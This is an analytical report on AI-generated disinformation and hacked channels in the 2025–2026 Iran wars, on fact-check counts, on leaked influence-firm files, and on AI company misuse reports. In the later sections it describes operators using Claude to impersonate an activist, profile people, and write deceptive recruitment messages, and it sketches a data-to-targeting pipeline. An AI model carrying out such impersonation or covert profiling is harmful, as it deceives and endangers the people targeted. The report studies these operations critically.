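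The link to the pro-Israeli account could also be innocent, because that account and PRISONBREAK could have separately bought engagement from the same seller. Of 83 accounts that had reshared one of the pro-Israeli account's posts, 70 looked like paid engagement accounts, and all 70 had also promoted PRISONBREAK. The researchers have only medium confidence in the link.

A larger gap is that all the hypotheses attribute the operation to a government. An Iranian exile organisation with paid staff could also have written in Persian, worked office hours and wanted an uprising. To match the timing of the air strikes, it would have had to get a tip from Israel or react very quickly to the bombing.

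Later reporting has made Israeli involvement more plausible. Israel Hayom (2026) interviewed a man it identifies only as O., who founded the influence operations branch that the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, set up in 2021. According to Iran International's *Mossad formed covert unit to speed Islamic Republic's fall*, the newspaper reported that the branch at first worked to force senior Iranian officials out of their posts, partly through damaging leaks, and O. said that overthrowing the Islamic Republic had become one of the Mossad's core missions. News Times (2026) adds that Israel Hayom described fake social media accounts and AI-generated influencers. O. had reason to make his own unit sound formidable, and none of this reporting ties the branch to the 53 accounts. An Israeli agency or contractor is still the best explanation, but X holds the registration data that might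 settle the matter.

### Could someone have made the video in 48 minutes?

Fittarelli and colleagues conceded that a professional team might have made the video without advance notice, but thought this less likely.

The concession deserves more weight than it was given. By June 2025 commercial video generators could turn a still photograph into a clip of several seconds within minutes, and photographs of Evin's entrance were easy to find. Forty-eight minutes is enough time to make a few attempts at a good clip and then perhaps blur the picture or add sound. Even the 13 minutes between the network's first post about the explosion and the video might have been enough for someone who already had the software open. The strikes also fell within the network's normal working hours, so the operators did not need a warning to be at their desks.

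The video is stronger evidence of foreknowledge if a team without advance notice was much less likely to post it so early than a team with notice. Suppose, for illustration, that a team with notice had an 80 percent chance of posting a fake this early. If making one took days, a team without notice might have had a 1 percent chance, and the video would multiply the odds of foreknowledge by 80. If making one took ten minutes, a team without notice might have had a 40 percent chance, and the video would only double the odds.

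The time stamp by itself is therefore modest evidence. The edited video that followed is somewhat stronger evidence, because its makers had at most two hours from the first strike to choose footage of abuses, generate new images and cut them together around a call to free the prisoners. A skilled editor who already had old protest footage could still have done this, but would have had to work quickly.

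Other evidence could help show whether the clip was made before the attack or quickly afterward. The company whose software made the clip may have a record of when the user requested it. Investigators could also compare the clip with the real damage. If the clip was made in advance, it would show the attack as the attack's planners expected it, so a mistake about which part of the building the bombs hit could point to preparation. A clip made quickly afterward should follow the first public reports, including their errors.

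Other evidence points to Israel as the operator, so the operator more likely than not knew about the Evin strikes in advance. But because that conclusion depends on Israel being the probable operator, it can't serve as independent proof of who the operator was.

### The prayer app, 28 February 2026

The United States and Israel launched a joint attack on Iran on the morning of 28 February 2026, the tenth day of Ramadan. At 9:52 a.m. Tehran time, shortly after the first explosions, the Muslim prayer-time app BadeSaba Calendar began sending its users notifications in Persian, and it kept doing so for about half an hour. The app had more than five million downloads from Google's app store alone. *Information warfare in Iran* (Olejnik, 2026) gives a figure of 37 million installs.

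The messages said that help had arrived, then called on soldiers to lay down their weapons and join the people. One message, quoted in CSIS's *How Will Cyber Warfare Shape the U.S.-Israel Conflict with Iran?*, promised "amnesty and forgiveness" to anyone who joined in defending the Iranian nation. Hackers also replaced the content of several Iranian news sites. Bloomberg's *Iranian Hacking Groups Go Dark Amid US, Israeli Military Strikes* (2026) reports that television stations were "repurposed" in the early hours of fighting.

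The app was chosen with its users in mind. Hamid Kashfi, a security researcher, told Reuters that it was a smart choice because religious government supporters use it, according to a report carried by CTV News. A soldier who would never follow an opposition channel might well have a prayer calendar on his phone. There is no sign that the hackers used data about individual users.

They also used their access while it still worked. Internet traffic in Iran dropped sharply at 10:36, about 15 minutes after the burst ended. Ynet reports that Israel's military intelligence had warned before the war that the Iranian government would cut the internet immediately, making it much harder to coordinate a revolution. Anyone who expected this had reason to send the most important messages in the first minutes. *Cyber retaliation from Iran is a problem for U.S. companies* (Gerut, 2026) cites the security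 company Flashpoint on further messages sent the next day, which gave surrender instructions to ordinary members of the Revolutionary Guard and listed places where protesters could supposedly gather safely. By then connectivity was about 4 percent of normal, according to CSIS, so few people can have received them.

The timing is better evidence of preparation here than at Evin, because the hackers had almost certainly broken in beforehand, but it does not prove they knew the date of the attack.

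*Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands* (Asadzade 2026) places Trump's televised appeal to the Revolutionary Guard a few hours after the strikes. In it, Trump promised immunity to those who laid down their arms. The app had made a very similar offer within the first half hour. The hackers may have worked from the same prepared message as the White House, or they may have guessed what Trump would offer, since amnesty is commonly offered to enemy soldiers and he had promised in January to help Iranian protesters.

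Nobody has claimed responsibility for the hack. LaPresse (2026) reported that the Wall Street Journal attributed it to Israel on the day it happened, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Schneier could imagine that either the United States or Israel had broken into the app earlier and then decided the war was a good use for that access. US Cyber Command did not immediately respond to Reuters, and CSIS found no official confirmation of an Israeli role.

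Israel certainly had a motive. Ynet reported, based on interviews with more than ten military and political sources, that Israel aimed to create the conditions for regime change and that its plan relied on crowds filling the streets after the first bombing. But the United States was fighting the same war and making the same appeal, so motive does not distinguish the two. The newspaper report is the only direct evidence, and its sources may have wanted Iranians to believe that Israel could reach every phone in the country.

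### Did anyone defect?

In March 2026 Asadzade found no credible reports of significant defections from the Revolutionary Guard or the military leadership, and no mass protests after the strikes. Instead, pro-government rallies took place every day. Washington Institute's *For Iranians to Rise Up, a Clear Path for Regime Defectors* counts five high-level defections during the crisis, none of them by soldiers. Two diplomats defected in January, before the war, after the government killed large numbers of protesters. An Interior Ministry official and two more diplomats defected during the war.

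American officials claimed much more, with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth speaking on 31 March of "widespread desertions". Holly Dagres, an analyst at the Washington Institute, found such claims hard to verify while the internet was down and thought they referred mostly to lower ranks who had left their posts. She cited late salaries, neglect by commanders and a wish to be with their families, but did not mention the app.

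Some soldiers may still have gone home after reading a notification, but there are no public data comparing desertion among the app's users with desertion among other soldiers. Those who received the messages also heard bombs and, soon afterwards, heard Trump's own offer.

The messages also came without a credible offer of safety. Dagres argues that people will not defect from a government that punishes treason severely unless they have somewhere safe to go, and neither the United States nor Israel publicly offered refuge, money or a guarantee against prosecution. An anonymous hacker's promise of amnesty is even less likely to persuade a soldier whose commander is next to him.

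Groups sympathetic to Iran responded with their own operations, but observers disagreed about how much they achieved. Flashpoint described the following day's activity as the most aggressive use so far of a pro-Iranian campaign called the "Great Epic", with psychological operations that imitated the app hack. A day later Bloomberg reported that Iran's hacking groups had played no meaningful role. Flashpoint analyst Kathryn Raines told Gerut that the groups posted screenshots as proof of their attacks, which could take weeks or months to verify. The groups may therefore have been active without doing much damage.

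### What AI added, and what access added

The operators of PRISONBREAK had no channel that Iranians trusted. AI helped them make up for this, because a dramatic picture of the explosion could persuade news editors to publish it to their own audiences. It also let a small team illustrate rumours as needed, from queues at banks to a burning prison. But AI could not give the accounts a following, and most of their posts got little attention.

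The app's hackers could already send alerts to millions of phones from a sender whose messages people were used to reading, so a few plain sentences were enough. They might have used a language model to polish the Persian, but any competent translator could have done the same work in an afternoon. The operation depended on breaking into the app, and most of the work for that was done before the war.

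Making more content with AI does not seem to have solved the problem of reaching people. The Intercept's *The Mossad Suffers a Crushing Defeat Entirely of Its Own Making* (2026) describes Persian-language accounts on X and Telegram that openly carried the Mossad's name and seal. They posted AI-generated videos of prison walls blowing open and of happy Iranians who had defected to Israel, which in The Intercept's view did "next to nothing". The article is hostile to the Mossad and infers the failure from the absence of an uprising, which is a very high standard for judging a few videos. Still, the accounts had official backing and ample access to AI, and there is no evidence that they influenced many people.

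An operator with both a hacked app and a convincing deepfake would be more dangerous. If the app had carried a realistic fake recording of a Revolutionary Guard commander ordering his men home, soldiers would have had more reason to obey than an anonymous slogan gave them. The attack would have resembled the 2022 Zelensky deepfake on a hacked Ukrainian news site, but with a better fake, delivered far more directly and in the first hour of the war.

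### A deepfake without a known sponsor

India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, and the two countries fought for four days. During the fighting, a video circulated in which Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, seemed to admit that Pakistan had lost two fighter jets. Someone had used AI to change his words in footage of an earlier press conference. The clip drew hundreds of thousands of views on X, and Indian news outlets reported the admission before fact-checkers showed it was fake.

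The clip would have been useful to the Indian government, and an Indian agency could have made it. So could any of the many people in India who were following the war online and wanted to hear that message. The forger needed only a public video and a voice-cloning tool, and no military secrets, because people were already arguing about the loss. Investigators have not traced the clip to a set of linked accounts that kept office hours and shared an email domain, as they did with PRISONBREAK. State direction is therefore possible but not established, and the case is best treated as a fast reaction to a war in progress.

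The clip also shows that an operation's immediate effect depends little on who sponsors it. Editors in a hurry believed the clip because it showed a familiar man at a familiar desk and confirmed what their audience hoped was true.

### Ruses and civilians in the law of war

The law of armed conflict permits much deception. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions allows ruses of war and lists misinformation as an example. It prohibits perfidy, which is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by deceiving him about protection under the law of war, for instance by pretending to surrender. Although Israel never joined the treaty, and the United States and Iran signed but did not ratify it, many of its rules also bind states as customary law.

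A fake report that officials have fled would normally be a lawful ruse, as would an appeal to soldiers to desert. An offer of amnesty would not be a lawful ruse if the sender used it to lure soldiers into the open and then attacked them, because the law protects people who have surrendered.

Messages to civilians are harder to judge under the Protocol, which requires the parties to take constant care to spare civilians in their military operations and forbids threats of violence whose main purpose is to spread terror. Eighteen minutes after the last bomb, PRISONBREAK told the people of Tehran to walk to a prison and assured them that it was safe. Anyone who went could have faced another strike, a collapsing building or armed guards. The app's list of "safe" gathering places created a similar risk in a city under bombardment.

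Lawyers disagree about whether a social media post counts as a military operation under this rule. Some read the duty narrowly, as covering attacks, troop movements and similar activities. Others extend it to anything armed forces do to advance the fighting, which could include a post timed to an air strike. Even on the broader reading, a prosecutor or court would have to establish that a state sent the message and what it knew about the danger. The sender's identity is still unproven in both Iranian cases.

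## Counts of false and AI-generated content in the first weeks of recent wars

Besides PRISONBREAK and the prayer-app hack, there were a great many false posts about the Iran wars of 2025 and 2026, and several organisations have tried to count them. AI-made images and videos were common in both wars, much more so than in the first weeks of the Israel–Hamas war in October 2023. Yet in June 2025 most of the false content that fact-checkers examined was still old or mislabelled footage. None of the counts can show how much of the material governments planned.

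### June 2025

*מיירטים פייקים* (*Ballistic Fakes*), a report by Yasur, Ram and Ring (2025) for the Israel Internet Association, covers 592 fact-checks from the twelve days of the war. The researchers found 534 by searching a Google database of fact-checks for "Israel" or "Iran" in 17 languages. The other 58 came from two Israeli groups that the database does not include, and the researchers analysed those separately.

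Of the 534 items, 76 percent showed something from another time, 63 percent showed something from another place, and 71 percent had a misleading caption or framing. One item could get several labels. China was the most common true location. For example, a 2015 firefighting drill there was presented as an Iranian strike on the Haifa oil refinery. AI-made content accounted for 105 items, or 20 percent.

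470 items, or 88 percent, had at least one of the three out-of-context labels, but some of these were AI fakes. The out-of-context and AI-made groups add up to 575 items, 41 more than the whole sample, so at least 41 items were in both. Out-of-context material made without AI, such as old or mislabelled footage, was therefore between 68 and 80 percent of the sample.

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body, surveys its network of fact-checkers every month. In EDMO's *Israel-Iran War* (2025), 31 organisations reported 1,502 articles for June, 212 of them about the war. AI-made content, on the war or any other topic, featured in 147 of the 1,502 (10 percent), a record at the time. EDMO's headline was that AI content led "the charge of false news", by which it meant that AI videos of the war were the false content its members had seen spread most widely. This is compatible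 with the Israeli finding, because a few very popular fakes can coexist with a much larger number of old clips.

### March 2026

The same network did far more work during the next war. EDMO's *Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026) counts 1,690 articles by 34 organisations in March, of which 665 (39 percent) were about the war. AI-made content featured in 338 of the 1,690 articles (20 percent), a count that again covers all topics.

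EDMO did not publish the number of articles that were about both the war and AI. It is at most 338, the total number involving AI, which is about half the number of war articles. If AI featured in the 1,025 articles that were not about the war as often as it did in February's articles, about 17 percent of the time, then roughly 164 war articles, or a quarter, would have involved AI.

In *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*, New York Times reporters Thompson and Cardia (2026) identified more than 110 distinct fake images and videos made with AI during the first two weeks of the war. The count is a minimum because it includes only the fakes they found, and it can't be used to calculate what percentage of content about the war was fake.

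Brookings found about 5,000 Community Notes on X that mentioned AI, part of a longer rise in such notes. They made up about 1.5 percent of all notes around the 2024 US election and 7 to 8 percent in the two months before the analysis.

| Count | Period | Sample | Unit | AI-related result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yasur and colleagues | 13–24 June 2025 | 534 fact-checks about the war | One checked item | 105 (20%) |
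| EDMO | June 2025 | 1,502 fact-checks on all topics | One article | 147 (10%) |
| EDMO | March 2026 | 1,690 fact-checks on all topics | One article | 338 (20%) |
| Brookings | Early weeks of the 2026 war | Notes on X, all topics | One note with an AI-related word | Over 5,000 (7–8%) |
| Thompson and Cardia | First two weeks of the 2026 war | Fakes the reporters found | One distinct image or video | Over 110 |

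For October 2023, there is only a description to compare these counts with. According to Brookings, AI content was present in the early days of the Israel–Hamas war but was "just a small fraction" of the misleading material. EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* quotes Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's verification team, who thought on 4 March 2026 that the war then under way might already have broken the record for viral AI fakes in a conflict.

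### Why the percentages do not form a trend

Yasur and colleagues' figure for June 2025 and EDMO's for March 2026 are both 20 percent, but they aren't directly comparable. The Israeli figure is a share of fact-checks about one war, while EDMO's is a share of everything its members published, including articles on immigration and Covid-19.

EDMO's rise from 10 to 20 percent is a better comparison, because the network asks similar organisations the same thing each month. Even so, the first war covered only 12 days of June 2025, and the AI share had already reached its March 2026 level in January, before the second war. The notes on X were also rising before that war, with surges after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach in Australia and violence linked to immigration enforcement in Minnesota. Better and cheaper tools probably explain much of the growth, and the war gave people another subject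 to use them on.

Fact-checkers also choose what to check, which can greatly change the share of AI content they find. One Jordanian organisation, Misbar, produced a quarter of the 534 fact-checks. Of the two Israeli groups, FakeReporter found AI in 6 of its 38 items, while Bodkim, which mostly checked claims by politicians and the media, found none in 20. The share of AI content in the same twelve days was 20, 16 or 0 percent, depending on whose checks are counted.

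It is hard to say whether this makes the totals too high or too low. Checkers can often expose an old clip by finding the original, but a good AI fake has no original to find, so they may have missed some. However, AI was a fashionable subject in June 2025, and checkers may have gone looking for it. They also often relied on error-prone detection software to decide what was AI-made.

EDMO's count can also include a popular fake many times. If ten members write about the same video, EDMO counts ten articles, whereas Thompson and Cardia would count one fake.

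The people who write notes on X can also be wrong about what is AI-made, and only a small fraction of notes ever become visible to ordinary users. Brookings searched the notes for a broad list of words that included "bot", so a note accusing someone of running a fake account would count even if the post did not involve AI-made images. The list also included "palm", after an old Google model, so the search might have caught notes about Dubai's Palm Jumeirah.

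The notes' writers have also changed and now include AI accounts. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that X began to allow automated note-writing in July 2025, and that by May 2026 eight AI contributors were writing half of all visible notes. R Street Institute's *New R Street Study* covers 24 AI accounts active between September 2025 and March 2026, a period that includes the start of the war. An automated writer may mention AI more or less often than a human, so part of the rise since 2024 could come from the change in writers.

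### Governments, supporters and people paid by the view

A fake video of a burning city could come from a government, a supporter of one side, or someone who earns money from views. None of the counts is broken down by motive.

X pays eligible users whose posts attract a lot of attention, although in the first week of the 2026 war it announced that it would suspend payments to users who posted AI-made war videos without a label. Copeland, reporting for BBC Verify that week, found AI-made videos and satellite images that had together drawn hundreds of millions of views. War fakes could therefore earn money, but large audiences don't show that a particular account posted for the money. EDMO thought that ideology and clickbait revenue were both likely causes, and did not try to sort the material by cause.

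State involvement is easiest to see when an official outlet posts a fake under its own name. In June 2025 the X account of the Tehran Times, a newspaper affiliated with the Iranian state, posted a video captioned "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". *The First AI War*, by the Canada-based Iranian fact-checking group Factnameh, traces the video to a TikTok account that regularly makes AI-generated scenes of destroyed cities. Editors at both the Tehran Times and Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster, may have been fooled at first, but the Tehran Times left its post up after Factnameh had exposed it, while Press TV quickly deleted a different fake.

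The Tel Aviv video would fit more than one category. A hobbyist seems to have made it for fun or for views, a state-affiliated newspaper used it as propaganda, and supporters could then pass it on because they believed it. The person who made a file can be different from those who used it in the war.

Covert operations are harder to identify. Brookings cites a report that traced one deepfake campaign to the Iranian government through identical videos and captions, shared hashtags and synchronised posting. The same kind of evidence exposed PRISONBREAK. Collecting it requires an investigation of the accounts, which a count of posts doesn't include. Marc Owen Jones, a media researcher quoted in Ward's *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war*, describes anonymous accounts that have changed their names several times and share AI videos. He says they often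 belong either to state-backed operators or to people after money, so these features don't show whether a state is behind an account.

IWPR, a media development organisation, published an account of Israeli public figures who learned that they were amplifying networks hostile to Israel but were not much bothered, because the material hurt their opponents at home. IWPR also reports that major Israeli broadcasters aired old videos and AI-made content in both wars and, in one case, presented flight simulator footage as the bombing of Iran.

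### Which side the false content favoured

Yasur and colleagues had an outside coder judge who stood to gain from each false item. The coder chose Iran for 72 percent of items, Israel for 24 percent and neither clearly for 4 percent. For AI-generated items alone, the shares were 90 percent for Iran and 10 percent for Israel. The researchers checked a sample of the coding and acknowledged that judging who stood to gain involved interpretation.

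The study's coder recorded who might benefit from the material but had no information about who made or posted it. The study therefore does not show the extent of disinformation "spread by Iran", although The Jerusalem Post reported that it did. Who benefits can also be unclear, since a fake picture of Tel Aviv in ruins makes Iran look powerful but could also win sympathy for Israel.

Differences in the supply of real footage could produce some of the imbalance without any Iranian plan. Israel asked people not to share pictures of places hit by missiles, and EDMO suggests that the resulting shortage helped fakes circulate. In Tehran, by contrast, residents posted so much real footage on the first day that Factnameh found none of the usual recycled images it had expected.

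The choice of fact-checker also affects the results, since the two Israeli groups concentrated on false content that could support Israel's story. False content in June 2025 probably did favour Iran somewhat, because EDMO's European members also found that most false stories exaggerated Iran's counter-attack. But the three-to-one ratio could easily differ in another sample.

There is no similar figure for 2026. In *A War of Narratives Powered by AI*, Factnameh found AI-made footage of an Iranian missile barrage on Telegram channels linked to the Revolutionary Guard. It also found AI-made videos of Guard members fleeing the country, which served the other side. Accounts that supported the Iranian government circulated an AI-made picture of a wrecked American radar in Qatar. Iran had hit and damaged the radar, so the image was false but its main claim was true, which makes it hard to classify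 in a simple count of fakes.

### Netanyahu's sixth finger

On 13 March 2026 the office of Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, released a low-quality video of him. Some viewers thought they saw six fingers on one of his hands, a well-known flaw in older AI images. They took this as proof that the video was AI-made and that rumours of his death were true. A misleading clip, said to show a strike on his house, encouraged the rumours, and X's chatbot Grok labelled videos of him as deepfakes.

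Netanyahu responded with more videos. In one, he ordered coffee in a Jerusalem café and showed viewers that he had five fingers, according to J-Wire's *Iran War and AI fuel fake images*. More video was unlikely to persuade people who had already decided that video of him was fake, and Ward reports that speculation about his death continued.

EDMO calls the case "reverse disinformation". In the usual liar's dividend, doubt about footage helps the person shown in it. Here, Netanyahu had to spend time dispelling the doubt, while his enemies and accounts looking for views could benefit from it.

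Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied similar reactions to the civil war in Sudan. In July 2023 a Sudanese politician, Mubarak Ardol, claimed that an embarrassing leaked recording was AI-made, though it was real. Of 105 popular replies to his post, 91 percent expressed distrust and 2 percent accepted his claim. In March 2024 the news presenter Jonny Gould shared an AI-made recording of the army's commander, and 82 percent of 106 popular comments were distrustful.

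Only about a tenth of the reasons Mohamed identified in those comments concerned AI, while more than a third were attacks on the presenter's motives. The samples are small and consist of the most-liked comments, but they suggest that people judge a recording mainly by who is sharing it and whom it hurts. If so, people used the supposed sixth finger to justify something they already wanted to believe.

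Many people online also dismissed a genuine June 2025 video of an Israeli strike on a busy Tehran street as AI-made propaganda for the Iranian government, according to Factnameh. Such disputes inflate the note counts because notes that wrongly call a real video AI-made, and notes that defend the video, contain the same keywords as notes that correctly expose a fake.

### Prevalence, planning and effect

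The counts are good evidence that by March 2026 fact-checkers and X users were dealing with AI-made content much more often than in 2024 or mid-2025. They do not measure what share of all posts about a war was false or AI-made, because none was based on a random sample of posts.

The counts are much weaker evidence of planning. Yasur and colleagues found that 27 percent of the AI-made items had already appeared before the war, mostly within the previous few weeks or months. Images of the Mossad's headquarters in ruins, for instance, dated from mid-May 2025. An operator preparing for war might stockpile such pictures, but Factnameh traced a prewar image of a fake crater to an art account. An early date therefore doesn't show whether an image came from such an operator or from a hobbyist.

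Counts also give every item the same weight. EDMO's account of June 2025 includes the PRISONBREAK video of Evin prison as one false story among many, although there is some evidence of advance knowledge. The prayer-app hack would probably not appear in any of the 2026 counts, because it involved no fake footage to check.

Counts also do not measure how a fake affected the people who saw it. Ward reports that AI-made videos of the American aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire were so convincing that President Trump said he had called his generals to find out whether they were real. If that is true, a few clips took up the time of the president, who could have ordered a response, but a tally would count each one the same as a clip nobody believed.

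## Leaked files and company reports on how operators use AI and personal data

Leaked company files and AI companies' records of their own users are better evidence of what operators do with AI and personal data than counts of fakes are, because they cover the people planning a campaign and not just what the public saw. Few of the operations they describe were related to the start of a war, but they help separate methods already in use from methods that are only advertised.

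### GoLaxy's files on Taiwan

GoLaxy is a Beijing company that openly sells analysis of public opinion. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded it in 2010, according to Defense One (2025). In August 2025, two Vanderbilt University researchers revealed internal GoLaxy documents, totaling 399 pages according to The Record. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes a firm that collects social media data to profile chosen users, then engages them through AI personas, which are invented characters that adapt to the person they are talking to. The firm claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and military institutions.

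The New York Times also reviewed the documents. According to its report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, GoLaxy privately claims that its Smart Propaganda System, or GoPro, can reshape public opinion on behalf of the Chinese government. The newspaper and the researchers read the same files, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Benson told The Record that he was "very skeptical" when he first saw the files. GoLaxy denies any affiliation with government agencies, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025), and Defense One found no public confirmation that the government controls it directly. Even if GoLaxy is independent of the government, it could still sell to the military.

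The material on Taiwan is the most relevant to a future war. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group. The group found detailed files on 170 politicians and about 23 million household registration records from closed databases. It also found entries on 75 political parties, 1,478 companies, more than 13,000 religious organisations and nearly 24,000 civic associations.

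Taiwan has about 23 million people, so the household records would cover almost everyone. An anonymous seller offered about that many Taiwanese household records on a hacking forum in October 2022, but nobody has shown that GoLaxy's copy came from that listing.

Records like these could help an attacker find a soldier's parents, but would not reveal what the soldier thinks of the government or whether he is afraid. GoLaxy seems to have had a directory of the whole population and detailed studies of a small elite. This data is better suited to pressuring leaders than to writing a different message for every citizen.

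There is less evidence that anyone used the system. The AI Incident Database's *GoLaxy GoPro* lists a reported campaign in 2020 in which the company tracked 180,000 Twitter accounts to counter opposition to Hong Kong's national security law. Researchers also say that the company ran campaigns against Taiwan. But tracking accounts is surveillance, and investigators would have to match particular fake accounts to the files to confirm the other claims. The documents also included photographs of Americans, which alarmed Goldstein. A photograph in a slide deck shows that the company had researched someone, or wanted a client to think so, but it doesn't show that the company ever contacted that person.

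GoLaxy had commercial reasons to exaggerate. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes how private firms became embedded in China's censorship, surveillance and propaganda. Schneier's *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* (2025) relays the point that financial targets and competitive bids shape such work as much as ideology does. GoLaxy's claims about its data holdings are more believable than its claims about persuasion, because a client could ask to see the database but would find it very hard to check whether anyone had changed their mind.

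### The Social Design Agency

According to Lund University's *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (2025), the Social Design Agency is a Moscow firm behind Doppelgänger, a campaign that began in 2022 and imitated established news sites to weaken support for Ukraine.

Its files are much better authenticated than GoLaxy's. On 4 September 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized 32 internet domains used in the campaign, and released an FBI affidavit with 190 pages of the agency's internal documents. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) reports that a separate leak of thousands of files had gone to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung and to Delfi Estonia. Some documents were in both sets, and the German newspaper had its copies before the FBI published anything, so a forger would have needed access to unpublished FBI evidence. The fake news sites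 also existed, so at least part of what the agency planned was carried out.

That does not make the agency's claims of success reliable. In the leaked files, it reported that its bots had posted almost 34 million comments in the first four months of 2024. That total would include any comments the bots left on each other's posts. CeMAS, a German research group, found that the agency's objectives for Germany included raising the approval rating of the far-right party AfD. The agency could take credit for any rise in the party's polling, even if it had not contributed to it.

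Gnida Project's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* describes newer leaked files, which include proposals for operations against Ukraine, Armenia, Israel and EU countries, along with screenshots of technical infrastructure and an internal chat server. It argues that the files link Russia's Presidential Administration to Storm-1516, a campaign that spreads invented stories about Zelensky. Jukes reports in *'Engineering Human Souls'* that the files use the term "cognitive strikes" for some coordinated efforts.

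The chat messages are probably the most useful part of the leaked files, because staff write to each other to get work done but write proposals to impress funders. The term "cognitive strikes" may describe a real method or may be a new name that helped sell an old one.

Western governments have also shown interest in such tools. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) reported that the US military wanted machine-learning technology for overseas propaganda campaigns, partly to "suppress dissenting arguments". The document is evidence that the Pentagon wanted to buy this technology, but not that it has used it.

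### From personal data to a message

Suppose an attacker wants some soldiers in a brigade to go home on the first night of a war. The attacker would first collect data by scraping social media, buying records from data brokers, stealing databases or taking information from phone apps. Software would then infer details such as who is a soldier, who has debts and who has a sick parent. The attacker would choose the people most likely to leave, write to them, and adjust the messages according to their replies. Language models help most with inferring these details and writing the messages, because people used to have to do both for one target at a time.

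Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) contains the best evidence of how much operators already use AI and personal data. It covers misuse of Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including nine influence operations and several surveillance operations.

People linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, ran one influence operation. They scraped more than 500 social media channels and grouped people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history. They used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of individuals. They also had an AI agent read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style and talk to his contacts, who apparently did not know an AI system was involved.

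Even here, the link between profile and message is partly a guess. Anthropic thinks the grouping was likely meant for tailoring messages, but the one mass message it describes was not microtargeted. The impersonators sent the same fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

The MEK case also makes it somewhat more plausible that an exile group ran PRISONBREAK, the network behind the fake Evin prison video. Anthropic found that at least one such group had paid media staff, Persian-language AI content and a formal approval process, although nothing ties the MEK to PRISONBREAK.

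A surveillance case is closer to the brigade example. An operator aligned with the Chinese government extracted conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and used Claude to find people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The profiles listed money trouble, separation from family and disillusionment, and flagged people with relatives still in Xinjiang. The operator knew no Arabic. Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and checked the deception for mistakes. The operator offered money for information about the units, but Anthropic does not report whether anyone accepted.

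This was an attempt to recruit informants, but someone who wanted soldiers to desert could use the same steps. It took several days and involved selected individuals, so it does not show that an operator could do the same to a whole army in one night.

Two commercial products covered more people in less detail. An Istanbul technology company used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform that covered all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies, using census data and millions of voter records. Another user, apparently working for the Israeli-Singaporean vendor S2T, had Claude sort social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and political leaning, about 25 posts at a time. One category was "military". Anthropic banned that account during the system's pilot stage.

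| Step | Documented in an operation | Advertised, or built without evidence of full use |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Scraped posts and chats; voter and census records | GoLaxy's records on nearly all Taiwanese |
| Inferring traits | Profiles of dozens of Iranians and of selected people in Syria | S2T's sorting of users across a region |
| Choosing an audience | People with possible access to Uyghur units | Targeting Malaysian voters by constituency |
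| Writing the message | Live conversations in an activist's style or a local dialect | GoLaxy's adaptive personas for large numbers of users |
| Using feedback | Answering replies as they came in; counting likes and views | Measuring whether beliefs changed, then adjusting |

None of Anthropic's nine influence cases involved location data bought from brokers. The operators mostly used information that people had posted or public bodies had recorded. Experiments are a more direct test than these cases of whether a message based on personal data persuades people better than a good general message.

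### US limits on selling personal data

Two sets of US rules restrict the sale of personal data to foreign adversaries. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, in force since June 2024, bars data brokers from providing sensitive data about people in the United States to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to entities those countries control. Sensitive data includes precise location, health and financial details, private messages, and information revealing that someone is in the armed forces. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the act.

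A Justice Department rule that took effect on 8 April 2025 applies to Americans and American companies generally, and adds Cuba and Venezuela to the list of countries. It prohibits selling data above certain volumes to those countries or to people and companies tied to them. The thresholds include precise location for more than 1,000 US devices, health or financial data on more than 10,000 people, and combinations of basic identifiers for more than 100,000 people. The rule sets no minimum for data that a seller markets as linked to current or recent government employees, including soldiers, or for location data from certain sensitive government sites. Americans who sell such data to other foreign buyers must include a contract term that bars them from reselling it to the listed countries.

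The rules would make it harder for an adversary to buy a list of American soldiers' phones. But they protect Americans' data, so a broker's records on Taiwanese or Ukrainians generally fall outside them. They also can't stop anyone from stealing a database or scraping public posts. The operators in Anthropic's cases mostly relied on scraping, so the rules would have made little difference to them.

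### What AI companies caught

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. In Category One, the content stayed in one community on one platform. In higher categories, it crossed platforms, reached real audiences, got into the news or affected events. The scale measures how far material spread, which is only weak evidence of whether anyone believed it.

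Anthropic rated eight of its nine influence cases:

| Operation | What the operators used Claude for | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts and scoring of employees | 4 |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, personas and content in several languages | 3 |
| Operation linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Reports, testimony for the UN, files on politicians and journalists | 3 |
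| Network supporting Bangladesh's Awami League | Invented news stories in fixed batches | 3 |
| French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | Voter targeting and about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
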